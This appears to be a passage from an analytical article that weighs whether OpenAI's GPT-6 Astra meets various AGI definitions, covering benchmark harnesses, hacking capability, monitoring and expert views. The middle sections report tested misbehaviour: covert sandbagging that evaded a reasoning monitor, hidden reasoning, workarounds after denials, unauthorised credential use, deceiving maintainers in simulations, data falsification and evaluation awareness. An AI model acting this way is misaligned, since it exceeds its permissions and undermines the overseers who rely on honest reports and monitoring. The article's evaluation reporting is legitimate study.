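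Nobody can test a spiritual concept, so a panel would have to use the definitions that OpenAI and others had already written.

### Seven verdicts

The table applies seven criteria to Astra. "Unknown" means that nobody appears to have published a suitable test. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, much of it from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch.

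| Criterion | Best evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on a test of office tasks, 41.4% on a test of business workflows | Not met | It fails too many tasks, and the tests cover only work on a computer |
| Cognitive profile: matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Very high scores in mathematics and science, but little sign of lasting memory | Unknown | No published score covers all ten |
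| Learning new tasks as efficiently as people | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Met for short games, otherwise unknown | The games have fixed rules and a definite end |
| Length of autonomous work: can complete projects that take people months | 29 hours without guidance on one hacking task | Unknown | No published time horizon |
| Self-sufficiency: could keep running without people | It depends on chips, power and repairs that people provide | Not met | It would stop soon after people disappeared |
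| Ability to defeat control if it tried | Critical rating for hacking; it can hide some of its reasoning when told to | Unknown | No published test covers a whole escape |
| Actual loss of control | Some unauthorised actions in simulations, but no sign of a wider plan | Not met | OpenAI can still restrict and stop it |

The verdict on the charter definition is the least certain of the three "not met" verdicts, because OpenAI's table gives no human scores for these tests. If skilled office workers would also fail most of the workflows, Astra's 41.4% might be higher than their score. It is also more than twice the 18.1% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But showing that Astra outperforms people at most work requires positive evidence, and the independent results provide little. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on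 one firm's version of GDPval, the test of office assignments.

The same firm, Artificial Analysis, also combines many tests into an overall index. OpenAI printed a version of the index in its own launch table, although Live Science presents the firm's results as contradicting OpenAI's. Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Anyone who called Astra AGI because of its general performance on such tests would have to call Fable 5.1 AGI as well.

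The charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous", and Astra has a stronger case on this requirement. It can fill in forms, update records and install software largely on its own once someone gives it a goal. On a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

For the cognitive profile, the main doubt is long-term memory. Astra can find specific passages in very long texts almost perfectly, but that only shows what it can do with text already in its input. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to its coding tool that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. Whether this counts as memory depends on how examiners treat tools. If Astra got no marks for storing new memories and full marks on everything else, it would score 90 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

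METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for Astra, and METR warns that it may skip some releases. The 29 hours in the table are a poor substitute because they measure how long Astra ran, not how long the task would take a skilled person. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and supervised it for safety, but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt its method to the official release. It could also split the work among up to 64 helper agents. This shows impressive persistence in one specialty, but it doesn't show that Astra could run a months-long project in another.

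No special test is needed to show that Astra is not self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, and people build, power and repair such sites. Buterin's version of the criterion depends on what AI could do if it already had robot bodies, and it is unknown whether Astra would meet that version.

### Two scores on the same games

The two ARC-AGI-3 runs used the same model but differed in how much it could retain between moves. With the standard harness, the only reasoning Astra keeps for later moves is what it writes in notes. The provider adapter keeps Astra's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses older material when a game runs long.

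ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six results, but the other five are nearly as good. The first row is more surprising because, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did far better with reasoning switched off in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from keeping a fuller record of the game itself. ARC Prize did not test the effect of the fuller record separately from that of preserved reasoning.

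ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to write. The argument for the adapter is that it is closer to how people use the model. OpenAI says its two changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

A panel comparing Astra with people should probably use the 99.9% figure, because people also remember their own reasoning, while one comparing it with other companies' models should use the 62.7% figure. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

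Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol also scored much higher once OpenAI preserved its reasoning, so part of the apparent jump to 99.9% comes from the change of harness.

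Other models may gain as much from a harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results. If the score holds up, a model from July that hardly anyone called AGI could play almost perfectly with a harness.

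Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize has 110 private games, so that is at least $171 per game. It paid human players about $18 for each game they completed. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By "efficiently" it mainly means with as little practice, so the cost doesn't count against Astra under this definition, though it would matter to an employer.

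### Skill at hacking and hidden reasoning

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack skills. Models at this level can attack many well-defended systems without human help. The rating describes Astra without its safeguards. The version on general release refuses advanced hacking tasks, and OpenAI planned to limit those abilities to a group of testers at first.

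The evidence for the rating is strong but uneven. Astra scored 100% on a test built from known flaws, some of which may have been in its training data. It scored 39% on a similar test built from flaws that became public after its training data ended, compared with 5.5% for Sol. In tests by the outside firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the claim that Astra can defeat such targets depends largely on OpenAI's own experts.

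In the same system card, OpenAI places Astra below its High level for AI research, at which a model helps as much as a very good engineering assistant would. Astra came fairly close on one of the tests, fixing 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken researchers hours or days. By OpenAI's own measure, then, Astra is exceptionally good at hacking but not yet as helpful as a very good engineering assistant. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans".

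OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it writes out less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. In one test, OpenAI asked a factual question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Sol and an older model wrote about the question anyway.

AISI, the UK's testing institute, tested how difficult a competition maths problem Astra can solve without writing any reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems before. When Astra solves problems this way, a monitor that reads only written reasoning has no evidence to check.

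This also weakens the evidence from other tests. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Nothing suggests that Astra does this unprompted in ability tests. But if Astra fails an escape test, a panel should be less confident that it was unable to pass than if Sol had failed.

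Monitors that also see the model's actions do much better. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a strict monitor with access to everything caught almost every attempt, although the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes failed to give the incident its highest priority. Astra also couldn't hide long reasoning from the monitor with full access, which caught it every time it secretly solved difficult maths problems alongside its assigned work.

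These results cover parts of an escape, such as breaking into systems and hiding a plan, but not the later stages, such as setting up copies on other machines and paying to keep them running. They also do not show how Astra would fare against all of OpenAI's defences at once. The verdict on its ability to defeat control is therefore "unknown", which is concerning given its Critical rating.

### What Astra does when something is in its way

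Most of OpenAI's tests suggest Astra tries to get around restrictions less often than Sol. After a warning or a denied request, Astra looked for a workaround in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it about half the time, and Astra never did.

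OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a simulator in place of the real tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged Astra responses, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, Astra took a credential from a running service and used it to read messages. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, so even a low rate can mean many incidents when a model is widely used.

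AISI got less reassuring results when it simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), it attacked software projects outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to deceive their maintainers. It did this in only 2 of 500 runs when AISI made clear that the internet was off limits. The difference suggests that Astra's behaviour depends heavily on how carefully people write its instructions.

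AISI later reported a higher figure, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. This conflicts with OpenAI's general claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. AISI and OpenAI could both be right about their own tests, since a model can be more cautious than another in office work but more reckless in a hacking exercise.

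Evaluation awareness makes all these figures harder to interpret. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly concluded that it was. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded this, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do on the open internet. But other companies' models have wrongly decided that real systems were fake and then attacked them. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, so Apollo does not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

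None of this amounts to an actual loss of control. OpenAI says it has not seen Astra act as part of a broader plan against its users or the company, and it has monitors that can stop the model. But this conclusion is provisional, because OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what its agent had done to the Medicare portal.

Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Outsiders cannot fill in the table for GPT-6.1 Astra because they have no access to it. But the reported reason concerns what the model tends to do, so OpenAI could not have decided whether to release it by determining whether it was AGI.

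### Who says AGI has arrived

**Success in business.** Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, but Expansión points out that he did not define it. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that AGI in this sense had already been achieved, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). If Huang still had this test in mind in September, then by his account AGI had arrived months before Astra.

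After the September post, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus had asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang's company supplied the chips that trained Astra, which is a good reason to ask him for evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong. Huang has described AGI as a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot.

**Learning, collaborating and building tools.** Forrester's case is more careful because it published its definition in August 2025, before it could know how Astra would perform. It defines AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It expects AGI to come in four stages and places Astra in the first, "competent" AGI. Forrester judges that Astra builds tools well but learns only within a single session and collaborates unreliably.

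Forrester's first stage is easy to reach, because a system only has to work effectively in one specific domain under close supervision, which most people would call narrow AI. Forrester also seems to have combined two experiments. It credits Astra with writing its own software libraries during the games and mentions this alongside the 62.7% score, but ARC Prize saw those libraries only in a separate test, with a third harness that gave Astra a place to run code.

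**Acquiring any human skill.** ARC Prize's definition is much more demanding, because it covers every skill a person can learn. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but does not claim it is AGI. According to TNW (2026), ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence.

**Matching all human cognitive abilities.** Toby Walsh would be amazed if Astra had done this. He says ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI. Marcus argues that Astra falls short of conventional definitions because it has advanced in areas such as programming but hasn't shown general capability.

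Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped to write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but has since pointed to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair if Marcus has replaced the definition with those requirements. But nobody has published a score for Astra under the definition either, so Forrester cannot claim that Astra has met it.

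**No usable definition.** Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, denies that Astra has achieved AGI because she thinks no definition is stable enough to support the claim. She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward, and that "smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, at what, and with which tools. Her argument also applies to anyone who is certain that Astra is not AGI.

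### Disagreements of fact and of definition

To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, we can ask whether the sides would still disagree if they accepted every test result. Forrester and ARC Prize probably would. Both accept the two scores, and neither thinks Astra can do everything a person can. They disagree about how much a system must be able to do before it counts as AGI.

Walsh's disagreement with Brockman is partly factual. If a serious search finds no trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, Walsh should become less sceptical. If it finds one, Forrester could still call Astra "barely competent" AGI without contradicting itself. Marcus and Huang may disagree about facts or definitions, and nobody can tell which until Huang says what he means by AGI.

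| Question about Astra | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do most office work better than professionals? | Fact | Blind comparisons on a broad sample of real assignments |
| Does it fail at things an eight-year-old can do? | Fact | A public search for such tasks, with the same rules for children and machine |
| Can it retain what it learns for months? | Fact | A long trial with corrections that change over time |
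| Does the adapter's memory count as Astra's own? | Definition | Agreement on which harness the label covers |
| Must AGI match people at every ability, or only most? | Definition | Agreement on a threshold |
| Can a system that needs close supervision be AGI? | Definition | Agreement on how much autonomy to require |

People can work on the factual questions without first agreeing on the definitions. An employer deciding whether to give Astra a three-month project needs to know whether it will retain her corrections, whatever she calls the system. But if the panel waits for the results before settling the definitions, each member can choose the ones that produce the verdict they already favoured.
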